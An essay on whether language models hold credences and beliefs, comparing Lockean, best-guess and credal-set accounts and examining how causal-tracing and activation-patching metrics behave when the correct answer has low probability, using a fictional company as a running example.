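Even if models have credences, the methods for measuring them may not work. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. But the system samples each reply at random, so it could have given other numbers.

Another method, like the one Nakkiran and colleagues used, samples many replies and treats the share that give an answer as the model's confidence in it. But that share depends on decoding settings such as the temperature, while a model's credence presumably doesn't. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and not excluding unlikely tokens. This removes the distortion from decoding settings, but they still see no positive reason to think the frequency of an answer matches a credence.

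A researcher can also look at the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Keeling and Street consider a ratio similar to the one in the Minimal Assent Connection, but reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure". If "yes" and "no" count because they express an attitude to the claim, these words should count too. Yet there is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". The result also changes if the researcher asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and neither wording is more correct than the other.

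Keeling and Street conclude that statements about models' credences may be generally false even if models have credences. Their warning is about the methods and doesn't rule out that some of the measurements are right.

Randomness alone is a weak objection, because a noisy measurement can still be informative. Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions from an inferred degree of belief, and found that for the best models a single stated probability achieved more than 90 percent of the same predictive success. They also described the same decision in three ways, telling a model that it should act if the chance of an event was above one third, that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could bet on the event at two to one. All three imply a threshold of one third. The strongest model they examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to that threshold each time,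 while weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet.

This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability measures something that also guides its choices. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept their results and still deny that it is a belief. They also found that it can change during a conversation. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the preceding reasoning. If these numbers are credences, some of them belong to a model in a particular conversation and not to its weights alone.

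None of this helps much with base models, which aren't trained to follow such instructions. Tracing studies usually measure the probability of one word after an unfinished sentence. This is cruder than any of the methods Keeling and Street criticize, because the model isn't responding to a complete claim. A study that raises the probability of "Leeds" from 0.12 to 0.30 hasn't shown that the model had a credence or that its credence rose.

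### Bare models and the systems around them

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, denied that a "bare-bones" language model, meaning the trained network without the software that turns it into a chatbot, has beliefs. It may be acceptable to say that this network knows "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". But this isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. After all, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", and there is no fact to know in that case. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* similarly holds that if such models have any implicit intentions, they intend only to predict tokens.

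Hofweber and colleagues think training for truthfulness could turn a model's states into beliefs. Shanahan thinks further training makes no difference to what the bare network does. He thinks the system around it matters more, because a believer must be able to check what it says against something outside itself, for instance by looking or by asking other people.

The paper dates from December 2022, when a typical system did little more than answer questions. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that the earlier paper was about when the word "belief" is appropriate and made no metaphysical claim about what models are. The word's original use is in situations where, for example, someone checks whether a pot is full of water and then acts on what they find. A simple chatbot can't do this, but Shanahan thinks we need less caution with the word as systems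 gain vision, tools and bodies.

Many systems have since gained such abilities. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that write programs, run tests and revise their plans when a test fails. An agent that looked up Fennick's address before booking a train would do something similar. Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question of belief as open, partly because such agents take their goals from users and often start each session with no memory of the last.

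However, these developments don't affect Shanahan's claim about the bare network, which is what tracing studies examine. When researchers trace "Leeds" through a network, there is no agent that could look up the address. On Shanahan's account, they are studying how the network encodes information, and calling that information a "belief" would be misleading.

### Representing the world in order to predict text

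The most sweeping sceptical claim is that a system trained only to predict the next word can't represent anything except words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A model that has to continue a physics textbook, for example, will do better if it represents some physics. They also point out that human thinking depends heavily on learning statistical patterns, and nobody concludes from this that people don't understand anything.

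They support this with an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. Although the networks were trained only on the symbols each process produced, their internal states came to encode how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far, along with information about symbols beyond the next one. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this as, in effect, the network's credences about the hidden state. The result shows that training on prediction alone can produce probabilities about the hidden states that generate a sequence. But the artificial processes were far simpler than the world behind ordinary text, and their symbols went straight to the network rather than through writers who could be mistaken.

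This answers the claim that a base model can't represent the world, but Hofweber and colleagues already grant that it might. They argue that truth isn't the standard of correctness for its states. A better reply draws on Herrmann and Levinstein, who point out that humans are partly the product of a process that maximizes genetic fitness, yet we track the truth in some areas as a by-product. If the goal of the process that shaped a state set that state's standard of correctness, a human belief would be correct whenever it helped someone have descendants. Hofweber and colleagues can't accept this, because they say that a useful false belief is still defective. They therefore need to explain why prediction sets the standard for a model's states when fitness doesn't set it for ours.

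One possible explanation is that human beliefs respond to perception, which normally shows us how things are, while a base model has only text. Goldstein and Levinstein's discussion of function suggests a reply. On some theories of representation, a state's function is whatever explains why selection kept it. Natural selection kept certain states in toads because they responded to small, dark, moving objects and so helped toads catch flies. Training may likewise keep a state because it tracks where companies are and so helps predict sentences about them. Such a state would fail in its function if it indicated the wrong city for a company, even though its ultimate use was prediction.

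For Fennick, we would have to know whether the state tracks where companies are or only where texts place them. The two nearly always agree, and when they differ, training usually favors tracking the texts. But a model might predict better by tracking both separately. It could then assign a high probability to "London" in an old business directory and to "Leeds" in a letter from the company. If a base model had a state that indicated Leeds in both cases, while its next-token probabilities varied with the source, it would be hard to argue that the state was only about text.

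## How probable an answer must be before it is believed

Suppose the pooled, normalized figures are the model's credences, so that it gives 0.43 to Fennick being in Leeds, 0.38 to London and 0.19 to Manchester. We still need a rule to get from these credences to full belief. Depending on the rule, the model believes that Fennick is in Leeds, that it is in Leeds or London, or only that it is in England.

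### Belief as credence above a threshold

According to the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley defended in the 1990s, to believe something is to have a high enough credence in it. Lockeans usually set the threshold above one half. With that threshold, nobody with coherent credences would believe both a claim and its negation, because the two credences sum to 1.

| Claim about Fennick | Credence | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 |
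|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in Leeds | 0.43 | no | no | no |
| It is in London | 0.38 | no | no | no |
| It isn't in Leeds | 0.57 | believes | no | no |
| It isn't in London | 0.62 | believes | believes | no |
| It is in Leeds or London | 0.81 | believes | believes | believes |
| It is in England | 1.00 | believes | believes | believes |

The model doesn't believe that Fennick is in any particular city at any of these thresholds. It believes at every threshold that the company is in England, but only because normalizing the figures excludes every answer except three English cities.

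The thesis doesn't specify the threshold. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) derive it from the model. They train a probe that gives every statement a probability of being true, false or neither, and they count a statement as a belief if "true" is the most probable label. Their threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among those beliefs. They need this threshold to adapt Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a belief must stay probable when one takes other open possibilities into account. The largest of three probabilities can be as low as one third, so the threshold can be well under one half.

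But whether a statement counts as a belief depends on how the probability of "true" compares with the alternatives, not on the threshold. A statement with 0.40 for "true" passes if "neither" has 0.35 and fails if "neither" has 0.45. This makes the test closer to the best-guess accounts below than to Foley's view.

### The lottery paradox

At a threshold of 0.55, the Fennick model believes that the company isn't in Leeds, that it isn't in London and that it isn't in Manchester, although it is certain that the company is in one of them. At 0.6, it believes that the company isn't in London and that it isn't in Manchester, which leaves only Leeds, but it doesn't believe that the company is in Leeds. A booking agent that reasoned from those two beliefs would buy a ticket to Leeds, even though its credence that the company is there is 0.43.

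These are small versions of the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing, so at a threshold of 0.95 we should believe of each ticket that it will lose. We also know that one of them will win, so our beliefs can't all be true. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, because the same thing happens in a lottery with 2,000 tickets. For any threshold below 1, some lottery is large enough to cause the problem. A language model with no information about Fennick that spread its probability evenly over 2,000 towns would be in the same position.

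Lockeans can reply that believing several claims separately doesn't commit anyone to believing them all together, because each claim carries a small risk of error and the risks add up. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, objects that we don't talk about belief this way. It is fine to say that you have high credence that Bob will be at the party and high credence that Carol will, but not high credence that both will. It is very odd to say that you think Bob will be there and think Carol will, but wouldn't say you think both will. If belief were just high credence, the two statements should sound equally good.

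Another way to avoid the paradox is to set the threshold at 1, a view Greco takes seriously in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*. If each belief has probability 1, the probability that they are all true is also 1, so the paradox disappears. But softmax never gives a rival answer a probability of exactly zero, so a language model whose credences came straight from its token probabilities would believe almost nothing about where companies are.

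### Belief as the best answer to a question

*Belief Is Weak* (Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre, 2016) argues that believing something, in the everyday sense, requires only thinking it likely, whereas asserting it requires nearly complete confidence.

Much of the evidence comes from which sentences sound natural. A person can say "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure it will," and can even add that there is a substantial chance it won't. But "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is" is hard to make sense of, which suggests that thinking and believing are the same thing. If so, believing something requires no more confidence than thinking it.

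Holguín argues that a thought can be reasonable even when it is more likely false than true. Suppose Ann holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, "Ann" is a reasonable answer, although she will probably lose. That answer is still reasonable if she holds 10 tickets out of 1,000 and everyone else holds one. So Holguín thinks there is no minimum credence for a reasonable thought.

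A thought can become less reasonable even as its credence rises. If three horses have chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent, it makes sense to think that the first will win. That no longer makes sense if the chances are 45, 50 and 5 percent, although the first horse's chance has gone up. No fixed threshold can give this result. On Holguín's account, it makes sense to think an answer is true when it is more probable than the other answers to the same question.

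The account therefore makes belief relative to a question, which Holguín treats as a set of answers, exactly one of which is true. For "Which city is Fennick in?", the answers are Leeds, London and Manchester, and the model can reasonably believe that Fennick is in Leeds. For "Is Fennick in Leeds?", the answers are yes and no, and "no" has the higher credence, 0.57. A model that completes the prompt with "Leeds" but answers no to the second question isn't necessarily inconsistent, although on the dispositional account its "no" would count against its believing that Fennick is in Leeds.

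Holguín applies the same idea to the lottery paradox. If the question is whether ticket 17 will win, we can think that it won't. If the question is which ticket will win, all the answers are equally good, so we have no reason to rule any out. The paradox arises only when we combine answers to different questions.

We don't have to name a single answer. With the Fennick credences, we could also reasonably think only that the company is in Leeds or London, or have no opinion. "Leeds or Manchester" would be an unreasonable answer because it leaves out London but includes a less probable city. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) gives a similar case in which five horses have chances of 40, 38, 18, 3 and 1 percent. Naming the favorite or the top three is a good guess, but naming the third and fifth is a terrible one.

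### Trading accuracy for information

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain this pattern as a trade-off. We want a guess to be true, but we also want it to narrow down the possibilities. They give a guess p the expected value

E(p) = P(p) × J^q

where P(p) is its probability, q is the proportion of possible answers that it rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values information. A false guess is worth nothing. Among three cities, "Leeds" rules out two thirds of the answers and "Leeds or London" one third.

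| Guess | Probability | Value if J = 1 | Value if J = 4 | Value if J = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leeds or London | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Leeds or Manchester | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| Leeds | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.08 | 2.00 |

Someone who cares only about being right should have no opinion. "Leeds or London" becomes the best guess when J reaches about 1.9, and "Leeds" alone becomes the best guess when J reaches a little under 7. "Leeds or Manchester" is never best, because replacing Manchester with London makes the guess more probable without making it less informative.

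Dorst and Mandelkern also notice that people avoid guesses that include one answer but leave out another that is nearly as probable. They suggest that we prefer a guess whose value can be clearly higher than its rivals', and they measure this by dividing its value by that of its best rival, using the J that makes the ratio largest. The result is 1.13 for "Leeds", because London is nearly as probable, and 1.24 for "Leeds or London". So their account permits the belief that Fennick is in Leeds but suggests that most people with these credences would name both cities.

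### Objections to weak belief

Someone who asks "Who do you think will win?" seems to assume that you think someone will, so perhaps people answer "Ann" just to be cooperative. Holguín responds that "Who are you sure will win?" carries the same kind of assumption, but people still answer "No one".

A more serious objection is that speakers don't seem to notice that belief depends on the question. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that James Bond is in London and a 20 percent chance each that he is in Berlin, Frankfurt or Munich. It is natural to answer "London" when asked which city he is in and "Germany" when asked which country. But anyone who gave both answers in a row would seem to think that London is in Germany. Holguín admits that this counts against the view, but points out that "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds just as contradictory. That sentence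 is true if Ann speaks only English but is able to learn Finnish, so we can miss a true reading of a sentence even when a word in it, here "can", clearly has more than one use.

In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke disputes the linguistic evidence that belief is weak. One test for weakness relies on the fact that "I don't believe it's raining" usually means "I believe it isn't raining". Clarke finds that several other ordinary English expressions for attributing belief fail the tests, so even if the verbs "think" and "believe" are weak, the ordinary concept of belief may not be. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* considers beliefs in conditionals, such as the belief that if Fennick isn't in Leeds, it is in London. It argues that defenders of weak belief have trouble treating these the way they treat other beliefs.

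The most important objection for language models is that such a belief doesn't justify doing what dispositionalists think believers tend to do. Holguín accepts that thinking Ann will win doesn't entitle you to assert it, bet on it at even odds or take it for granted when making plans.

Holguín also argues that credences don't determine what someone thinks. Two people who both give the favorite a 35 percent chance may differ, because one thinks it will win and the other has no opinion. On this view, the difference is a choice, though it may be automatic and unconscious. So we couldn't tell what a language model believes about Fennick even if we knew all its credences. The answer it gives might be the nearest thing to a choice, but under sampling, a random draw outside the network picks that answer. The model would "choose" London nearly as often as Leeds, and each choice of London would be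 irrational by Holguín's standard.

### Lower and upper probabilities

So far, each city has had one exact credence, but Manchingal and colleagues give each answer a range. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, making five versions of each by varying which weights they adjusted, how fast the weights changed and which training examples they used. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any of the five versions gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. Every weighted average of the versions falls between these limits. The set of all such averages is called a credal set, and using it avoids having to decide which version to trust most.

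The system then applies a rule called interval dominance, which discards any answer whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. If only one answer is left, the system commits to it. Otherwise it presents all that remain. Suppose five versions of the Fennick model gave Leeds between 0.35 and 0.50, London between 0.30 and 0.45, and Manchester between 0.12 and 0.25. The system would discard Manchester, because 0.25 is less than 0.35, and present Leeds and London. If all five versions gave exactly 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19, it would commit to Leeds, because when the versions agree the rule picks the most probable answer, however low its probability.

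Manchingal and colleagues apply the rule to their Paris example, where the likely first tokens are "Paris", "The" and "Lyon". Neither "Paris" nor "The" dominates the other, so the system can't commit to a first token. After it pools the complete answers by meaning, it commits to Paris.

They give figures for a similar case, in which a passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question is what the families make.

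| Candidate | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| First token "special" | 0.029 | 0.938 |
| First token "Special" | 0.013 | 0.847 |
| First token "food" | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| First token "They" | 0.000 | 0.037 |
| All written-out answers with this meaning | 0.776 | 1.000 |

The highest lower probability of any token is 0.029, and all four tokens have upper probabilities above that, so the system can't discard any of them. The main disagreement is about a capital letter. The search produced five distinct answers, which every version classified as having the same meaning. Together they had a probability of at least 0.776 in every version, leaving up to 0.224 for answers that the search hadn't written out. The system adds this unexplored probability to the upper probability of every meaning, because the missing answers could have that meaning, so the last figure in the table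 is 1.000. The system committed to the meaning shared by the five answers, which was correct.

On two sets of multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, the systems committed to an answer on 73 to 91 percent of questions and were right on 90.5 to 98.4 percent of those. On trivia questions without a supporting passage, they committed to a meaning on only 24 to 46 percent and were right on 95 or 96 percent of those. These results are impressive for a rule with no adjustable threshold. However, the five versions share a base model, so if that model had learned Fennick's old London address, all five might give the same wrong city.

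The rule is also closer to the Lockean thesis than it looks. On 2,250 prompts, it disagreed only nine times with a simpler rule that commits when the lower probability is at least one half. If an answer has only one rival, the rival's upper probability includes all the unexplored probability as well as its own, so the rule commits to the answer only if its lower probability is more than half. The rule could commit to an answer with less if several rivals divided the rest between them, but this rarely happened.

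### Answering without believing

The threshold for answering is one half when an error loses as many points as a right answer gains. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses κ points, and saying nothing scores 0. With credence c, the expected score for answering is c − κ(1 − c), which is positive when c is greater than κ/(1 + κ). When κ is 4, the threshold is 0.8. Manchingal and colleagues applied this rule to the lower probability of the best answer. On questions about a passage, their Llama system answered 54 percent with 93 percent accuracy when an error lost half a point, and 16 percent with 100 percent accuracy when an error lost four points.

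With a credence of 0.43, the Fennick model should answer "Leeds" if an error loses it less than about three quarters of a point, and otherwise abstain. Its credence is the same in both cases, so a different decision about answering doesn't mean a different belief. Many tests don't penalize errors, so the threshold for answering is zero. A model trained to score well on such a test should always answer, even with a credence of 0.04. We can infer from its reply which answer it ranks highest, but not whether it is confident.

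The trivia results show that a system can know a good deal about questions it declines to answer. If the three systems had given their best-supported answer to every question, they would have been right 56 to 77 percent of the time. We can infer that they would have been right on roughly 43 to 68 percent of the questions they declined. Those answers would ordinarily be called guesses, but they are far more accurate than random ones.

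A system can also fail to commit for reasons other than doubt. When the trivia questions came with a passage, the systems committed on only 1 to 6 percent of them, although their best answers were right for 76 to 86 percent. One fine-tuned version had learned to write answers in lower case while the others used capitals, which spread the probability over too many wordings for the search to cover.

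Commitment doesn't always indicate belief either. When Manchingal and colleagues gave the Gemma system 250 harmful requests, it committed to refusing 97 percent of them. All five versions agreed on the response, but a refusal isn't a claim about the world.

### Thinking and being sure

Goodman and Holguín (2022) argue in *Thinking and being sure* that "believe" can mean thinking something or being sure of it, and that these two states bear on what we should do in different ways. We are sure of our own names and where we were born, even if we can imagine evidence that would change our minds. We may think that it will rain this month without being sure of it.

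People who ask which city a model believes Fennick is in often want only its answer, and the best-guess account fits that use. In this sense, the Fennick model can believe that the company is in Leeds even though its credence is 0.43. A booking agent with that credence should look up the address before it buys a ticket. If it can't, it should prefer Leeds to London.

If "believes" means the agent can take the address for granted, a credence of 0.43 is far too low. A Lockean threshold fits this use better if it rises with the harm a mistake would do, but because of the lottery paradox, the agent can't safely combine many such beliefs without checking the credence of the conclusion. Interval dominance is useful for testing whether an answer depends on the details of fine-tuning. It can't replace a high threshold, because five versions of a model can all rank Leeds first while none of them gives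 it much probability.

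## What causal tracing measures when the right answer is improbable

Researchers who want to find where a model stores a fact often look for the hidden states that make the right answer probable. Chalmers notes that people propose causal tracing as a way to locate "belief" or "knowledge". It is less clear what researchers have found when the model gives the right answer only a modest probability to begin with. When an answer like "Leeds" has a probability of 0.12, the result depends heavily on how they measure a hidden state's effect.

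### Blurring the subject and restoring one state

The method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They run the model on it in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save all its hidden states and record the probability of "Seattle".
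2. In the noised run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can still tell that a place name should come next, but it has lost most of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

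They repeat the third run for every token and layer. Two differences summarize the results:

total effect = P(clean) − P(noised)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(noised)

Here P is the probability of the right answer. The total effect is how much the noise lowers P, and the indirect effect is how much P recovers when a single state is restored.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer base model that OpenAI released in 2019. The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The new finding was the effect in the middle of the network, at a token several words before the answer.

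Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately to find out which was responsible for the effect. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They then held the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values while restoring a hidden state. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that these states act through the MLP layers above them. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt.

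The last token of the subject isn't always the important one. When GPT-2 XL completes a sentence about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive states are at "Mitsubishi". In "Fennick Ltd", we might also expect them at "Fennick".

### How improbable the traced answers were

Causal tracing looks very clean on famous landmarks. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes a Space Needle example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In Stanford NLP's tutorial *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, "Seattle" has a clean probability of 0.976, and the runner-up, the beginning of "Bellevue", has 0.003. How one measures the effect hardly matters in these cases, because there is only one serious answer.

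Across the 1,000 facts, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.47 percent in the noised run, according to the supplement to the original paper. (The supplement also gives an average of 15.0 percent after restoring the layer 15 state, a gain of about 6.5 points, but the main text gives 8.7.) So the best-known evidence about where a language model stores facts comes largely from answers to which the model assigned a probability below 50 percent.

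Meng and colleagues chose facts for causal tracing by letting GPT-2 XL continue a sentence with greedy decoding and keeping the cases where it named the right answer before any other capitalized word. They used everything before that answer as the prompt. The right answer was therefore always the most probable next token, even though its probability averaged only 27 percent.

Under this procedure, the Fennick prompt would become "Fennick Ltd is based in the city of". "Leeds" would be the top token, with a probability of at least 0.25, and "the" would no longer take probability from it. Hase and colleagues used a looser rule, keeping the original prompt and accepting a fact if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens of the greedy output. Of the 652 facts they kept for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, 163 had a next-token probability below 0.02. Fennick would pass this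 test too, although "Leeds" has a probability of 0.12 and "London" ranks above it.

Averaging effects in percentage points also gives confident answers more weight. The Space Needle fact has a total effect of 92 points. If noise lowers "Leeds" from 0.12 to 0.03, the Fennick fact has a total effect of 9 points, so the Space Needle counts about ten times as much in the average. Hase and colleagues avoid this by dividing each indirect effect by the total effect for the same fact, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. However, this magnifies small changes when the total effect is small. A change of one percentage point is about 1 percent of the total for the Space Needle but 11 percent for Fennick.

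### Two patches with opposite verdicts

Suppose the noised run gives "Leeds" 0.03 and "London" 0.04, and researchers try restoring two different hidden states, A and B.

| Run | Leeds | London | Share of the total effect on "Leeds" recovered | Leeds–London logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.12 | 0.16 | | −0.29 |
| Noised | 0.03 | 0.04 | | −0.29 |
| Patch A | 0.12 | 0.16 | 100% | −0.29 |
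| Patch B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 22% | 0.92 |

Patch A fully restores the probability of the right city, but it doesn't favor that city over its main rival. "Leeds" is three quarters as probable as "London" in the clean run, in the noised run and after the patch. The noise made both cities four times less likely, perhaps because the model could no longer tell that the subject was a company, and Patch A undid this. The patch restored something like "name a city", although judged by probability alone, state A looks like the place where the model stores Fennick's address.

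Patch B raises the logit difference by 1.20, which takes "Leeds" from three quarters as probable as "London" to two and a half times as probable. But it recovers only 2 of the 9 lost points, so a researcher judging patches by recovered probability would probably ignore it.

Opposing components could produce this result. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so contributions to a logit difference roughly add up. Suppose one component adds 1.20 in favor of "Leeds" because of something the model learned about Fennick, and another adds 1.20 in favor of "London" because so many British companies are based there. In the clean run they cancel out. The noise disables both, so the difference stays the same. Patch B restores only the first component, so the preference for "Leeds" appears. Both cities remain improbable because nothing has restored the tendency to name a city.

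If this explanation were right, the model would have specific information about Fennick that its next-token distribution doesn't show. But a patch can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model's computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the rival answer often has a high probability before the patch, so any disruption that evens out the model's predictions will lower that probability and look like a recovery. They recommend checking each answer separately.

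Under Patch B, the log probability of "Leeds" rises by 0.51 and that of "London" falls by 0.69, which together make up the 1.20. If the patch had lowered only the logit of "London", all the other tokens would have shared the lost probability in proportion to their own, and "Leeds" would have risen only from 0.03 to 0.031. So Patch B must also have raised the logit of "Leeds" relative to those of most other tokens.

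### What each measure hides

| Measure | Patch A | Patch B | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 0.09 | 0.02 | components that work against an answer that is already improbable |
| Rise in log probability | 1.39 | 0.51 | whether rival answers rose too |
| Rise in logit difference | 0 | 1.20 | whether either answer is still plausible |
| Normalized logit difference | undefined | undefined | how small the original change was |

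Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so the same contribution to a logit can change the probability by a lot or a little. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Adding 2 to the logit for "Leeds" would raise its probability from 0.12 to 0.50, but from 0.001 to only 0.007. A component may therefore seem unimportant just because the noise left the answer with very little probability.

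Probability also can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that this hides components that work against the right answer. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that make the right answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name, the right answer's average probability fell to 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could then lower it by at most 3 percentage points, and measuring probability revealed only one of the two heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and measuring it revealed neither head, though measuring the logit difference still revealed both. In the Fennick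 example, a component that favors "London" could lower the probability of "Leeds" by at most 3 points, while a helpful one could raise it by 9 or more.

Log probability shows proportional changes to an improbable answer better than probability does, but both give Patch A full credit because they leave out "London". Log probability also can barely rise once an answer is nearly certain.

Raising both answers' logits equally does not change the logit difference, so Patch A does not increase it. The difference would also be 0.92 if a patch left "Leeds" with a probability of 0.0005 and "London" with 0.0002, even though the model would then be very unlikely to name either city next.

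Zhang and Nanda normalize the logit difference by dividing the change a patch causes by the gap between the clean and noised runs. This works well when the noise reverses the model's preference. For Fennick the gap is zero, so the result is undefined. If the noised probability of "London" were 0.041 instead of 0.04, Patch B would score about 50, even though a score of 1 is supposed to mean full recovery.

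Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but recommend computing several measures, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run. The choice of measure can change the main result, that the last subject token plays a special role. Zhang and Nanda retested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared the effects of MLP layers at the last subject token with those at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones as measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as measured by the logit difference.

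Restoring several layers together has a similar influence. In the same study, restoring windows of three, five or ten MLP layers had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. A sharp peak may therefore reflect the combined effect of several layers rather than a fact stored in one of them.

### Choosing the rival answer

A logit difference compares two answers, but adding noise to the subject doesn't supply the second one, because the noised subject doesn't refer to any other particular thing. Many researchers therefore replace the subject with a similar one. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of patching activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

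Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping subjects to adding noise, which gives the model inputs unlike any in its training. With swapping, the clear peak that noise had produced around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL was no longer noticeable. They don't conclude that the original peak was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping produced the sharper peak.

A swap finds only the states that deal with what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds the states that deal with the landmark, while replacing the English prompt with an Italian one finds those that deal with the language. Swapping Fennick for a company in Bristol would show what makes the model answer "Leeds" for one and "Bristol" for the other, but it might not show why the model gives "London" a higher probability than "Leeds".

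Whether a patch seems to work can depend on the choice of rival. Suppose noise lowers "Manchester" from 0.08 to 0.03, and Patch A brings it back to 0.08. The Leeds–Manchester logit difference is 0.41 in the clean run, 0 in the noised run and 0.41 after the patch. Patch A then recovers the whole difference when the rival is "Manchester" and none of it when the rival is "London". If the rival were "Milan", a patch that restored only "an English city" might look like one that restored Fennick's address.

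Averaging over several alternative answers is a partial solution. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the confidence level that a model chose with the average logit of the nine others. This makes the result less dependent on an arbitrary choice of one alternative, but an answer's logit can be well above the average and still below that of the strongest alternative.

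### Current safeguards

Recent studies often report a normalized logit difference and add checks against its known weaknesses. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two answers together have a probability of at least 0.30, which excludes patches that merely disrupt the model's output. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log probability of each answer alongside the logit difference. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses only examples in which the two runs clearly favor opposite tokens.

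These precautions are sensible, but they tend to exclude improbable answers. "Leeds" and "London" have a combined probability of 0.28 in the clean run, so even a patch that fully restored the model's normal behavior would fail the 0.30 test. The Fennick model also doesn't clearly prefer "Leeds" in one run and "London" in the other.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) scores complete answers instead of first tokens, which avoids a different problem. It adds the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, each given the ones before it. For Fennick, this would reverse the clean run's preference, because "London" leads "Leeds" by 0.29 as a first token, but "the city of Leeds" leads "the city of London" by 1.61.

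### Tracing a mixture of experts

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied tracing to models in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts. For every token, a router selects a few experts in each layer, 8 of 128 in the Qwen3 version they tested and 2 of 8 in Mixtral.

They added noise to the subject and restored the combined output of the experts at the last token of the prompt. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose the most effective layer and an expert within it, then tested those choices on 128 others. In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one by 0.901 on average. Restoring the contribution of one expert raised it by 0.463, or 51.4 percent of the layer's effect. Using a contribution from an unrelated fact changed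 the difference by −0.032, so the expert wasn't just helping the model name an answer in general.

Lu and colleagues also measured the two answers separately. The logit of the right answer rose by 0.394 and that of the wrong one fell by 0.069, so most of the gain came from the right answer. The right answer became more probable in 67.2 percent of cases, but it never became the most probable token. A component can therefore make the right answer more probable in most cases without making the model state it.

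In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert the router selected. Together, the two did better than other pairs by 0.303 on average. Researchers looking only at whole layers would have found a positive effect in both models and missed this difference.

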